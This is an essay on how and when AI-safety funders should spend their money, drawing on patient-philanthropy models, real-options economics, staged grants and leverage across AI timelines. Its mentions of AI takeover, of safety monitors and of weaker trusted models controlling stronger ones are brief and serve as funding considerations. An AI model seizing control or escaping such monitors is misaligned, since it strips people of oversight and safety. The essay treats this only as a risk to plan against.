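Some donors wait because of other economic reasoning. At a real return of 5% a year, $1 million becomes about $2.7 million in 20 years and $131 million in 100. A donor who cares as much about people in the next century as about people today may do more good by investing, if the cost of helping does not rise as fast as the investment grows.

Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford, modelled funders who support the same cause but differ in how heavily they discount the future (*Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, 2021). In the simplest versions of the model, patient funders spend nothing early on because impatient funders already cover those years, and impatient funders spend nothing later. Trammell thinks that under some conditions a patient funder should keep investing for centuries.

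80,000 Hours, in *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good*, raises two objections to saving money to give later. Humanity might destroy itself first, or people might become so rich that philanthropy can do little for them. In AI safety, these are the main scenarios to plan for. If money becomes useless when transformative AI arrives, and each year brings a 10% chance of arrival, a dollar saved for a year at 5% is worth an expected 94.5 cents. Waiting would increase expected useful spending only if the return exceeded about 11%. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* concedes that nobody has a simple model of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

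Trammell's point about other donors still applies. Cook and Corlouer assume that one funder controls all the money, but a real foundation has to ask which years other donors will underfund.

### Dickens's rule of equal payments

Michael Dickens wanted to know how much of his charitable fund to give each year. *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026) starts from the idea that a donor who knew the arrival date would give the same amount every year until then. Early gifts can have compounding effects and late gifts benefit from better information, so a donor who can't tell which matters more may reasonably spread the money evenly.

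A donor who doesn't know the arrival date splits the fund among the possible dates in proportion to their probabilities. If arrival in five years and arrival in ten are equally likely, the donor spreads half the money evenly over five years and half over ten, giving 15% of the original fund in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next five. In general, the share of the original fund to give in year T is the sum of p(t)/t over every possible arrival year t from T onwards, where p(t) is the probability of arrival in year t. Assuming a median arrival time of seven years, Dickens calculates a share of about 20% in the first year and less each year after that.

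Suppose a foundation starts with $100 million at the beginning of 2027 and gives equal probability to arrival at the end of 2029, 2035 and 2045. Under the rule, it would spend $16.6 million a year through 2029, then $5.5 million a year through 2035, then $1.8 million a year through 2045. About half the money would be gone by the end of 2029.

Dickens advises donors to recalculate before each donation, since even the absence of transformative AI is new information. Recalculating makes little difference in this example because a falling schedule of this kind already allows for uneventful years. If 2029 passes without transformative AI and the other two dates remain equally likely, the new annual payment is $5.8 million instead of $5.5 million.

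Dickens assumes equal payments rather than deriving them. Diminishing returns give a stronger reason for them, although exactly equal payments would also require investment returns, decay and the chance of success to balance out. Dickens leaves out investment returns because he expects only about 5% a year after inflation. A reader replied that funds betting on AI might return 50% to 100% a year, and Dickens answered that a few good years are no reason to expect more.

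### Why the answers differ

In an earlier model by Dickens, the optimal spending rate never exceeded 5% a year, even with a median arrival only ten years away. The model assumed that money left over after a safe arrival could still do good, so every dollar spent on safety had an alternative use. In a draft version that gave leftover money no value, the optimal rate was much higher. Cook and Corlouer also give it no value, which partly explains their high rates. In a later comment, Cook guessed that capital would probably be useless after superintelligence and that donors should therefore give more aggressively.

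The philosopher Will MacAskill disagrees about when money will be most useful. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a July 2026 Forethought podcast episode, he argues that donors who take transformative AI seriously could plausibly multiply their money ten to a hundred times. He would spend most of it during the intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly improves AI, partly because AI workers could then replace human ones. A draft he wrote suggested that a large donor might give away about 5% of its current budget before the end of 2029, which is less than 2% a year.

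Carol N (2026) replied in Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* that the figure should be 30% to 50%. Many future donors already hold shares in AI companies, so a boom would enrich them too. A donor with $1 billion might provide half of this year's funding. If that money grew tenfold while total giving reached a trillion dollars a year, the donor would provide only 1% of it. New organisations also take years to find good projects and earn trust, however much money arrives later.

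Carol N has the better argument about the next few years. Saving for the explosion works only if the shares rise, the donor can sell them in time, and people with money can still affect what happens. If AI-company donors do arrive late with far larger sums, Trammell's reasoning also supports giving early, because those donors will leave the early years underfunded. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026) makes a similar case to small donors, who can start projects now for large foundations to expand later. But MacAskill has identified a real weakness in the faster schedules. If AI makes safety research much cheaper shortly before the danger peaks, a funder with nothing left will miss the best time to buy it.

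### Newer models

Gan (2026) models that final period in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, following an AI company for 18 months as its systems advance from automating coding to outperforming top experts. The company starts with 50% of its computing power in research on more capable AI, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety, with more of the shift early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the initial chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise have received during the period.

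Early safety work does better than later work because its results reduce every later risk, although this can reverse if the productivity of safety research rises fast enough. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), adds that early knowledge also loses more of its value before later models appear. In one test, the best date for a safety pause stayed the same even though safety research became three times as productive over the period. The risk figures are assumptions, and results about how a company uses its chips may not apply to how a foundation spends its endowment. Still, the work gives a reason to spend early even within the explosion, rather than leave most of the money until its last months.

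*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) comes from a different tradition, the study of economic growth. It finds that society spends far too little on AI safety and should spend more immediately. It covers how much to spend overall, without offering a year-by-year schedule.

### Bringing the 2022 inputs up to date

The Cook and Corlouer model has about 40 inputs. Cook estimated them and reports spending at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". The numerical search can also miss the best spending schedule. The main results are therefore best read as directions and rough sizes.

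Some of the model's simplifications matter more at high spending rates. In the model, returns to spending follow the same curve every year, although Cook and Corlouer accept that grantmakers were short of good projects and of staff to assess them. Going from 3% of capital to 30% in one year, a tenfold increase in grants, doubles research growth on the default curve, but growth would increase less in a field that cannot hire that quickly.

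Cook and Corlouer consider the treatment of outside research their model's biggest weakness, especially for long timelines. If universities, companies and governments do most of the useful work, the funder's own schedule hardly matters. The model also assumes that spending cannot delay AGI. If campaigns or laws could delay it, early spending on influence would be worth more, though Cook and Corlouer expect the effect to be small.

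Timelines have changed the most since 2022, when a median of 2030 was about eight years away and a median of 2040 about eighteen. Kokotajlo's March median of 2030 is now closer than any in the table, which suggests a rate above 30% a year at medium difficulty. Ord's median of 2038 is about twelve years away, which puts the rate between 12% and 30%. The forecasting panel's median of 2050 puts it between 10% and 12%. A foundation with $100 million and Ord's median would spend $12 million to $30 million in the first year, if the other inputs still held. Updating the probability curve would raise the rate further, because Cook and Corlouer's curve gives very little chance of arrival in the first few years, which no longer fits the shortest forecasts.

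The effect of wealth on the best spending rate is harder to judge. Cook estimated that $4 billion or more was available for AI safety, based partly on the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed within weeks of publication. In the model, a smaller fund should spend at a lower rate. But AI companies have since created much more wealth, and Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* discusses how much of it may soon reach charities. If a single funder held all that money, its best spending rate would rise. An existing foundation also has reason to spend faster if most of the new money will arrive later.

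Some donors have already sped up. Cari Tuna, who gives with Dustin Moskovitz mainly through the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, says in a 2026 piece for Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that they are approaching a spending rate that would use up their fortune. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its total giving across all causes grew by more than half in 2025. The complaint that funders spend only 3% of their capital may no longer apply to the largest funders. If the field has already received the money, additional grants will have lower returns.

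The strongest reason to slow down is the prospect of AI that can do safety research. Cook and Corlouer assumed that money would buy little research in the final months, so a funder who expects it to buy a great deal should save more than their spending rates allow. That funder still has to spend some of the money early. MacAskill and Carol N both value grants that make it possible to give more, and more effectively, during the critical period.

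## The value of holding money back and paying in stages

A funder who saves money for a time when AI can do safety research holds what economists call a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to make, expand, delay or stop an investment later. It resembles the financial options that gas utilities buy, except that the holder may end up with a factory or a research institute instead of gas. In Cook and Corlouer's model, spending is a smooth flow that the funder can adjust each year. Actual grants often come in large sums that the funder cannot recover, and it has to decide whether to pay each one now, later or only in part.

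### When waiting is worth something

Delay has option value only when the investor cannot recover the money after spending it, does not yet know what the project will be worth, and can choose when to start. If the money were refundable, the investor could start at once and stop after bad news without losing anything. If the payoff were already known, the investor would learn nothing by waiting, and if the offer were about to expire, the investor could not put off the decision.

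*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected income is worth $1,100 today, so a firm that builds now gains $300 on average. A firm that waits a year and builds only if the price has risen gains $386 on average, in today's money. Waiting loses a year's sales, but the firm avoids paying $800 for a factory that would be worth only $550 if the price fell.

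A manager who approves any project worth more than it costs would build right away, because that test compares building now only with never building. In Pindyck's example, the firm should build right away only if the factory costs less than $642, or if it costs $800 and the chance of a price rise is at least 88%.

Pindyck then lets the firm lock in next year's price on a futures market. The firm can now build today without risk, but it would still gain only $300, so it should still wait. Hedging like that done by gas utilities protects a buyer from a bad price, but it doesn't let the buyer abandon a bad project.

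### From forests to factories

Economists first worked out the idea for land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered natural areas that people can develop but cannot restore. They concluded that a planner who expects to learn more about an area's value should put an extra value, called quasi-option value, on leaving it alone for now, even if the planner is indifferent to risk. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result from a plan for a ring road through the public forests around Paris. He concluded that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible decisions too often.

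The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on cost-benefit analysis, uses a forest as an example. Keeping the forest for two periods is worth 320 if its genetic information proves valuable and 60 if not. Keeping it for one period and then clearing it is worth 140. A planner who waits one period to find out can keep the forest if the news is good, or clear it if the news is bad and get 140 instead of 60.

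For a decision that the planner can put off, the general expression is

quasi-option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

where D is the later benefit of developing the land, P is the later benefit of preserving it and E means the average over everything that might happen. In the first term the planner learns the facts and then picks the better use. In the second, the planner picks whichever use is better on average. The difference cannot be negative.

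*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel 1982, published in a journal in 1986) extended the reasoning to companies. It opens with the example of a canal through Everglades National Park, which a government can put off building but cannot undo once it is built. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 textbook *Investment Under Uncertainty* then made the approach standard in the economics of investment.

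Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, found that the simplest model in Dixit and Pindyck's textbook is formally equivalent to the one he built with Arrow. An investor gains from postponing only by learning in the meantime, and that information is valuable only because they can still postpone. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, later distinguished quasi-option value, which measures what learning adds for someone who has already decided to wait, from Dixit and Pindyck's option value, which measures the net benefit of waiting.

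### How far a project's value must exceed its cost

McDonald and Siegel asked when an investor should pay a fixed cost, I, for a project whose value, V, rises and falls at random. The investor should wait until the value reaches a threshold:

V* = I × β/(β − 1)

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √([(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²)

Here r is the discount rate and σ is the volatility, the typical size of a year's percentage change in the project's value. The cost of waiting, δ, is what the investor gives up each year by not owning the finished project, as a share of its value. For example, the holder of an option to buy an apartment building does not collect the rent. For a safety funder, δ would be the protection a finished project could have given this year.

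In Pindyck's main case, r and δ are both 4% and σ is 20%, so σ² is 0.04. The terms in r − δ vanish, β is 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2) = 2, and the project must be worth twice its cost before the investor should pay. If δ, the cost of waiting, is 12% and r and σ stay the same, β is 2.5 + √8.25, or about 5.37, and the threshold falls to about 1.23 times the project's cost.

| Cost of waiting per year | Threshold at 20% volatility | Threshold at 30% volatility |
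|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.00 times the cost | 2.76 times the cost |
| 8% | 1.39 | 1.78 |
| 12% | 1.23 | 1.48 |

Greater volatility raises the threshold for investing, even for an investor who does not mind risk, because waiting preserves the chance of a large gain and limits the loss from bad news.

A rising δ describes a project that steadily loses value, but transformative AI is more like an event that ends the opportunity on an unknown date. McDonald and Siegel add the yearly probability of such an event to the discount rate, and if the project's value otherwise has no trend, δ rises by the same amount. An 8% chance each year raises both rates from 4% to 12%, so β is 3 and the threshold is 1.5 times the cost. This is higher than the 1.23 for a steady loss because the project keeps its full value in every year without the event and may still become more valuable. *Strategic investment under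 uncertainty* describes the same two ways of modelling a competitor's arrival, and both favour earlier investment.

Even at a 35% chance each year, close to the low end of the November forecasts for white-collar automation, the threshold would be about 1.25. Short timelines therefore remove most of the reason to wait, though the expected benefit of a large irreversible grant should still clearly exceed its cost.

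Some companies seem to invest in roughly this way. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compared Canadian copper mines' expansion decisions with the price at which the theory implies they should expand, and found that the theory explained both the size and the timing of the expansions well. But safety work has no quoted price from which to measure volatility, as copper does, so a funder who put σ = 20% into the formula would be guessing.

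Misjudging a grant's basic value may matter more than leaving out its option value. The OECD cites a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. The formula is more useful to a funder for seeing how the threshold changes than for calculating it precisely.

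### A grant in two payments

A funder can often keep some of the value of waiting without delaying the whole project. Suppose a new safety institute costs 100 and will produce work worth 160 if there is enough time before transformative AI, but only 20 if there is not. At even odds, the work is worth 90 on average, so a funder who commits the full 100 loses 10 on average.

Now suppose the funder pays 20 to start the institute and 80 only after a clear signal that there is time. If there is time, the funder pays 100 in all and gains 60. If there is not, the funder stops and loses 20, assuming the first year's work has no value on its own. The average result is a gain of 20.

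A clear signal may never come. A funder who has already paid 20 should then pay the other 80 anyway, because that 80 buys work worth 90 on average. Counting the first payment, the funder ends up with the same average loss of 10 as if it had committed everything at the start. If the signal comes with probability s, the average gain is

20s − 10(1 − s) = 30s − 10

Staging breaks even when s, the chance of a signal, is one third. A board that refused on principle to pay the 80 without a signal would average 40s − 20, so it would need a signal at least half the time to break even. This rule is easier to enforce, but it costs the funder an extra 10 on average whenever no signal comes.

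Signals can also be wrong. If a signal always arrives but is right only 80% of the time, the gain from staging falls from 20 to 6, and below about 71% accuracy staging loses money.

Waiting for the signal may also make the institute less useful. If the signal is certain to come but the delay destroys a share c of the 160, the average gain is 20 − 80c, which reaches zero when the delay destroys a quarter of the value. The losses add up if the signal is also uncertain. When the delay destroys a tenth of the value, the signal has to come 60% of the time for staging to break even.

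At better odds, full commitment makes a profit too, and staging has to beat it.

| Chance that there is time | Gain from paying 100 at once | Gain from staging with a certain signal and no delay cost | Share of the 160 that delay can cost before staging stops being the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −10 | 20 | 25% |
| 70% | 18 | 36 | 16% |
| 90% | 46 | 52 | 4% |

A funder who is 90% sure that there is time should pay for the whole institute at once, unless the delay from staging would do almost no harm. Staging helps most when the funder is close to indifferent between funding the project and not funding it.

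Institutes also take time to build. Majd and Pindyck's *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* studies projects that an investor pays for in stages, that have a maximum speed, and that return nothing until they are complete. An institute that can absorb only ten new researchers a year fits this description fairly well. A funder who pauses it for a year cannot make up the lost time by paying double the next year, so c may be larger than the length of the pause suggests.

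### Grants that create options

In the staged example, the funder can be sure of having an institute to expand. Without the first grant there might be no institute, which changes the argument for waiting. *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* finds that the option to expand later generally reduces the incentive to invest now, while the option to get money back raises it. A funder who could create the same institute from nothing in 2030 would have less reason to start today. But if only groups that exist by 2028 can grow in time, the funder has to pay early to be able to expand one later.

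In the mid-1980s, oil prices fell and became harder to predict. According to Pindyck, oil companies paid more than ever for offshore leases but spent less on developing them. A lease gave a company the right to drill later, which was worth more in an uncertain market, and drilling used up that right.

A seed grant, a small payment to start a new organisation, works like a lease because it buys the chance to spend more later. Suppose the grant costs 10 and produces nothing useful by itself. One new group in four succeeds, and a successful group can turn a further 50 into work worth 150 if there is time, a gain of 100. If there is an even chance of having enough time, and the funder learns whether the group has succeeded and whether there is time before making the second payment, the chance to expand is worth 12.5 on average (1/4 × 1/2 × 100). After subtracting its cost, the seed grant gains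 2.5 on average, although most such grants fail.

That gain depends on the 50 being available later. If the chance of follow-on money is below 80%, the seed grant loses money on average. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, who study the financing of new companies, call this financing risk. Investors who fear that later funding won't be available provide more at the start, which protects the company but lowers the value of the option to stop. The loss is greatest for the most innovative ventures, because that option is worth most for them. A foundation that makes many seed grants therefore needs a reserve to expand the successful ones, or good reason to expect that another funder will.

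Toby Ord's essay for Forethought gives two examples of how far early work can grow. In 2009, he and Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give more to charity, and 17 years later more than 10,000 people had joined. Ten years before the essay, Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Both are well-known successes, so they don't show how often seed grants fail.

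### When delay is the irreversible choice

A funder who delays a grant keeps the money but loses time that can't be recovered. Environmental economists study a similar conflict. A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke cannot recover the cost if the pollution turns out to be harmless, but greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years if a government acts too late. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis overlooks both the unrecoverable cost, which biases it towards early action, and the permanent damage, which biases it towards delay. The balance depends on how large the uncertainties are and how fast they will shrink.

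Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) examined when a government should begin prevention at once even though it expects to learn more about the danger. The prospect of better science does not by itself justify waiting, because the damage may grow while the science improves. In AI safety, this might happen if a company deploys more capable agents each year without adequate monitors, or if good researchers take other jobs and do not return. The share c in the staged grant is meant to capture such losses, so a funder who sets it at zero assumes that delay causes none.

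Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* considers a decision-maker who can learn only by making an irreversible commitment, such as releasing a genetically modified organism. Waiting then brings no information, so the usual argument for it can fail altogether.

Safety funders learn about AI progress whether or not they spend, but they find out whether a new team can do good research largely by paying it to try. Uncertainty about timelines can therefore be a reason to hold money back, but a funder who is unsure about a team usually has reason to make it a small grant now.

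### How venture capitalists pay in stages

Venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies, have long dealt with doubts about teams. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf point out in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* that investors often cannot know whether a product or business will work until they invest in it. When Sequoia Capital and Kleiner Perkins each invested $12.5 million in Google in 1999, it was a brand-new company that claimed to have a better search engine. In *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015) describe a sequence of investments as the way to learn what a very new technology is worth.

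Venture investors divide their money into more, smaller stages when a company is harder for outsiders to judge. In *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, Gompers (1995) examined a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies and found that investors checked on them more often in industries with fewer physical assets, more research spending, and market values that depended more on future growth. A research company that fails may have almost nothing to sell, unlike one that owns buildings and machines.

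By those measures, a new safety organisation is a strong candidate for staging. It owns little beyond some computers, spends nearly everything on research, and may look busy for years without producing anything useful. But Gompers's data show how investors behave, not whether staging made the companies more successful. Venture capitalists also have evidence that grantmakers lack, such as sales and the price other investors will pay for a share. A grantmaker who checks progress every six months may push researchers towards results that are easy to display, and staff with only six months of secure pay will spend part of that time looking for their next jobs.

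### What if the uncertainty lasts too long?

Ord objects to waiting because the uncertainty about timelines will probably last until it is too late to respond carefully. Option theory supports him on the central point. The OECD writes that if nobody can resolve the ignorance, "there is nothing to be gained by delay."

On Kokotajlo's March forecast, the passing of time alone will not give the staged institute the signal it needs. A funder who waited until January 2029 and learned only that arrival had not yet happened would still face a 49% chance of it in the next four years. Another four years without arrival would lower the four-year chance only to 35%.

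But staging can be worthwhile even when a signal isn't certain to come. In the institute example, a one-in-three chance of a signal is enough if delay does little harm. Evidence about AI can change opinions much faster than the passage of time alone, as METR's estimate did in November, although a warning that AI is close comes too late for an institute that needs several years to mature.

Ord's objection is also much weaker against staging meant to test the grantee. A funder can usually see within a year or two whether a new institute has hired good people and begun useful research, even if experts still disagree about timelines by decades. The institute is working in the meantime, so the funder learns this without postponing the project.

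Money that a funder holds back entirely has to meet a stricter test. Ben Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* gives the general rule that an investor should go ahead with a project when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. A board reviewing its reserve can apply this rule by naming what it still expects to learn and which grants the answer could change. If it expects to make the same grants whatever it learns, option value gives it no reason to hold the money back.

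## Where a dollar does most: short, medium or long timelines

A board has to estimate what each grant would achieve on each timeline before it can tell which grants new evidence might change. The probabilities alone don't show how to divide the money, because a funder may be able to achieve little even on a likely timeline. Anything it funded might be finished too late, or governments might already have paid for the work.

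### Probability times leverage

Leverage is how much good a given resource does if a particular timeline turns out true. To weight a scenario, a funder multiplies its probability, p, by the leverage of its money there, L:

w = p × L, where L = 0 for work that would not be ready before arrival

Suppose a foundation has $1 million to grant at the start of 2027. It gives short timelines a 50% chance, medium 30% and long 20%. It can pay for monitors for current AI models, which take months to build, or for student outreach and doctoral training, which take about seven years to produce a researcher. The scores below are invented.

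| Grant | Benefit if short | Benefit if medium | Benefit if long | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Training | 0 | 5 | 15 | 4.5 |

Training is the better grant here, even though it has a 50% chance of coming too late. Monitors become the better grant if the chance of short timelines rises above about 55% and the chances of medium and long timelines shrink in proportion.

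With the more valuable grant in each case, the weights are 3 for short timelines (0.5 × 6), 1.5 for medium and 3 for long. Short and long timelines have equal weight, although the foundation thinks short ones are two and a half times as likely.

If returns never diminished, the whole budget should go to the better grant. Suppose instead that each dollar helps on only one timeline, and that each doubling of the money aimed at that timeline adds a fixed benefit proportional to its leverage. The best split is then proportional to probability times leverage, which gives 40% to short timelines, 20% to medium and 40% to long. Splitting by probability alone would give 50%, 30% and 20%.

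### Forethought's estimates

Real leverage figures are much harder to find. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note from January 2026, compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It leaves aside how likely each date is.

The note separates two ways of improving the long-term future. The first is to lower the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. Lowering it by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × V, where V is the value of the future if no takeover happens. The second is to raise V, for instance by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup. A higher V does no good if AI takes over, so the gain has to be multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover.

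The two authors, Mia and Will, each compared V across the three dates by guessing four probabilities and multiplying them. Every probability assumes that AI has not taken over and that the earlier rows have gone well. Mia's figure comes first in each cell.

| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of nearly all resources by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
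| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to enough people with good values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding serious failures in moral reflection or in bargaining between value systems | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Published product | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

The future is 29% more valuable on medium timelines than on short ones by Mia's figures and 54% more by Will's, which the note rounds to 30% to 50%. Very fast progress makes it easier for one company or government to gain overwhelming power. On long timelines China is more likely to lead, and both authors put the risk of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if China gains a decisive advantage. The note lists the medium future as 55% to 90% more valuable than the long one, but Mia's four figures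 for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not the 0.14 given, which cuts her gap from 93% to about 75%.

Most of the difference between 2027 and 2035 comes from the two rows about values and reflection. If those rows were the same for both dates, the medium future would be worth only 4% to 6% more than the short one. Mia calls her numbers in both rows "illegible guesses", and Will is particularly unsure about reflection. They warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked short timelines first.

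The estimates also assume that nearly all the value lies in reaching one of the best possible futures. A funder who mainly wants humanity to survive would care most about the row on other catastrophes, where the three dates hardly differ, so the 30% to 50% premium would largely disappear.

### Why direct work and money peak at different dates

If the future is worth 30% to 50% more on medium timelines than on short ones, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in 2035 would need to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027 to do as much good. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once would have that much more effect on short timelines, because skilled people would be scarcer than money and there would be no time to train more. It concludes that work against takeover probably has the most leverage on timelines of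 two to ten years, with direct work at the shorter end of that range.

It argues that funding is most useful if timelines are long, because new projects can't grow fast enough in two years to use tens of billions of dollars well, but they might in ten. Slower progress would also make it more likely that there is a period when funders can hire AI researchers that have roughly human ability and remain under control. Funders wouldn't need to recruit these researchers and could run as many copies as they could afford.

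Resources can also compound. The effective altruism community, which supplies much of the safety money, has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates its resources would multiply by 2.6 to 9.3 in ten years. But other donors and governments would have the same ten years to notice the problem, and by then would probably have taken many of the best opportunities.

The case for funding medium timelines is stronger for the whole pool of money than for a single foundation. A limit that applies only to spending of tens of billions of dollars doesn't stop a foundation from spending $100 million before 2028. Its next grant may do the most good if aimed at short timelines, even if that isn't the best use of the last billion dollars in the field.

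The conclusion also concerns which arrival date to prepare for, which is a separate question from when to spend the money. Forethought's examples of work that suits later arrival include outreach to students, support for junior political candidates who may later hold senior office, and building a safety research community in China. All of these need funding years before they produce results. Detailed plans that use existing techniques suit short timelines better.

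For work that improves the future after takeover has been avoided, the note tentatively favours timelines of more than ten years. Takeover seems less likely on those timelines because people will have done more safety research, and because slower progress gives weaker, trusted models a better chance of controlling stronger ones. An argument for shorter timelines is that today's models learn from human writing, which may make them easier to train to act on human values than whatever replaces them.

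It is unclear whether a funder can raise V by more on a long timeline. People will understand the problem better by then, but today's safety community has influence through its close ties to the leading AI companies, and could lose it if governments or Chinese companies take over AI development. Suppose the chance of avoiding AI takeover is 60% on short timelines and 80% on long ones. Long timelines then have more leverage unless the funder's ability to improve the future falls by more than a quarter. That is not a large fall over twenty years, so the preference for long timelines could easily reverse.

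### The case for slow work

Toby Ord, in his essay for Forethought, wants society at large to do more to prepare for advanced AI arriving early, when society will be least ready. But he thinks people who already work on AI safety are hedging strongly against early arrival, and may even have begun to bet on it. He sees many more calls for work on very short timelines than on long ones. These calls are weak evidence about budgets, which he partly acknowledges when he says the full portfolio is hard to know.

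Ord lists work that can pay off handsomely after a number of years:

- founding a research field, an organisation or a movement
- writing a book or doing foundational research
- completing a doctorate or making a major career change
- rising through a government or another large organisation
- training promising students

Toby Ord hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared that AGI was too close. Many people working on the largest risks have since told him that the book inspired them. After finishing it, he thought there was no time for another, but he now thinks that argument is weaker than it seemed. He puts the odds that AGI arrives before a five-year book project could pay off at one in five, so the project would keep 80% of its expected value.

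A slow project with this lead time beats a fast one if, when finished in time, it would be at least 1.25 times as valuable (1 ÷ 0.8). With an even chance of arrival within five years, it would have to be twice as valuable. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the next.

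Ord's 80% figure doesn't account for work doing more good on some timelines than on others. Suppose the fast project does three times as much good if AI arrives within five years as it does if AI arrives later. On Ord's odds, the book must then do 1.75 times as much good as the fast project in the later case to break even. At even odds, it must do four times as much. Ord partly allows for this, since he expects AI safety to be less neglected later and says this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

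One published reply to the essay argues that most people should focus on short timelines. Its writer gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years. The writer argues that near-term plans are easier to target because less will have changed, and that short timelines are riskier, so there is more risk to reduce. Work for short timelines also usually stays useful if timelines prove long, in the writer's view, while work for long timelines is less often useful if they prove short. The writer concedes that long timelines would matter more if much of the work should go towards improving the future after takeover is avoided.

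The claim about transfer is convincing for experienced teams but less convincing for the tools they build. Another reader objected that Anthropic and other companies have used short timelines to justify pushing AI forward, which does harm on any timeline. A third thought Ord had misread the field, saying that many researchers work on problems other than alignment as if they had decades and rarely ask how anyone would solve those problems if AI came soon.

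Work that misses its deadline may also keep some value. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nesov (2025) argues that research with distant payoffs is worthwhile even for people who expect AI soon, because unfinished theory could give a starting point to AIs that can do research. A critic replied that each hour of deep theory takes an hour away from monitoring or policy, and that a flawed theory could mislead those AIs. In the earlier example, scoring training at 1 instead of 0 on short timelines raises the break-even probability only from 55% to 60%. Partial credit of this size can favor a slow project when the options are close, but it can't justify one that will probably be far too late.

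### The case that windows are closing

*We need unhobbled donors*, the 2026 appeal to small donors, argues that a dollar in 2026 can buy things that a dollar in 2028 cannot. At the time, the American midterm elections were a few months away, the Trump administration was still forming its position on AI, and candidates worried about AI safety were running for office. Campaigns in 2026 would shape what politicians ran on in 2028. Campaigns also needed many donors, because even a rich donor could give each campaign only $7,000 directly.

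New organisations also need time to earn trust, and recruits need time to learn the field before they can do useful work. Large new donors will at first choose mostly among existing organisations, so anyone who funds a new organisation now influences what those donors can support later.

The argument about organisations is stronger than the one about elections. The midterms are over, but another national election follows in 2028, and political windows can also open later, as in Ord's picture of 2035. A donor who waits until 2030, however, cannot then buy an organisation a five-year track record. The appeal's author works in communications, policy and field-building, which would all benefit from the advice. The author is confident that donors should give early but less sure how much it matters.

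On Forethought's July podcast, Will MacAskill, the main advocate of waiting, worried that his case for saving might fail if philanthropy can grow only by learning real-world lessons one after another, which no amount of AI labour could speed up. The episode also presents the case for waiting as much weaker for small donors, and his disagreement with Manifund is about large ones.

The best reply to the closing-windows argument is that donors learn. One donor put money into a fund that could pay only registered charities, then regretted it a year later after deciding that the best opportunities were elsewhere. Another reader illustrated the point with invented numbers. Suppose a dollar for a favourite project is worth as much today as $1.70 for the same project next year. If the donor might find something better in the meantime, $1.40 that can go anywhere next year may be worth just as much.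 Waiting is then better if the money is likely to grow by more than 40%, instead of 70%. Others answered that donors learn mostly from the projects they fund, so they learn less in a year of waiting than in a year of giving.

Ord and the advocates of early giving disagree less than they seem to, because early spending can fund slow work. An organisation started in 2027, for example, may matter most in 2035. The harder choice is between funding such projects and funding a monitor needed next year.

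### One donor and the whole field

Arguments about the right split often confuse how the whole field should divide its money with where one donor's next dollar should go. Suppose the field spends $500 million a year, and the right division is $300 million (60%) for fast work and $200 million (40%) for slow work. If other funders plan to spend $360 million on fast work and $120 million on slow work, a donor with the remaining $20 million should give all of it to slow work, even if they agree that fast work should get more overall. Splitting the donation 60 to 40 would add $12 million to fast work, which already has too much.

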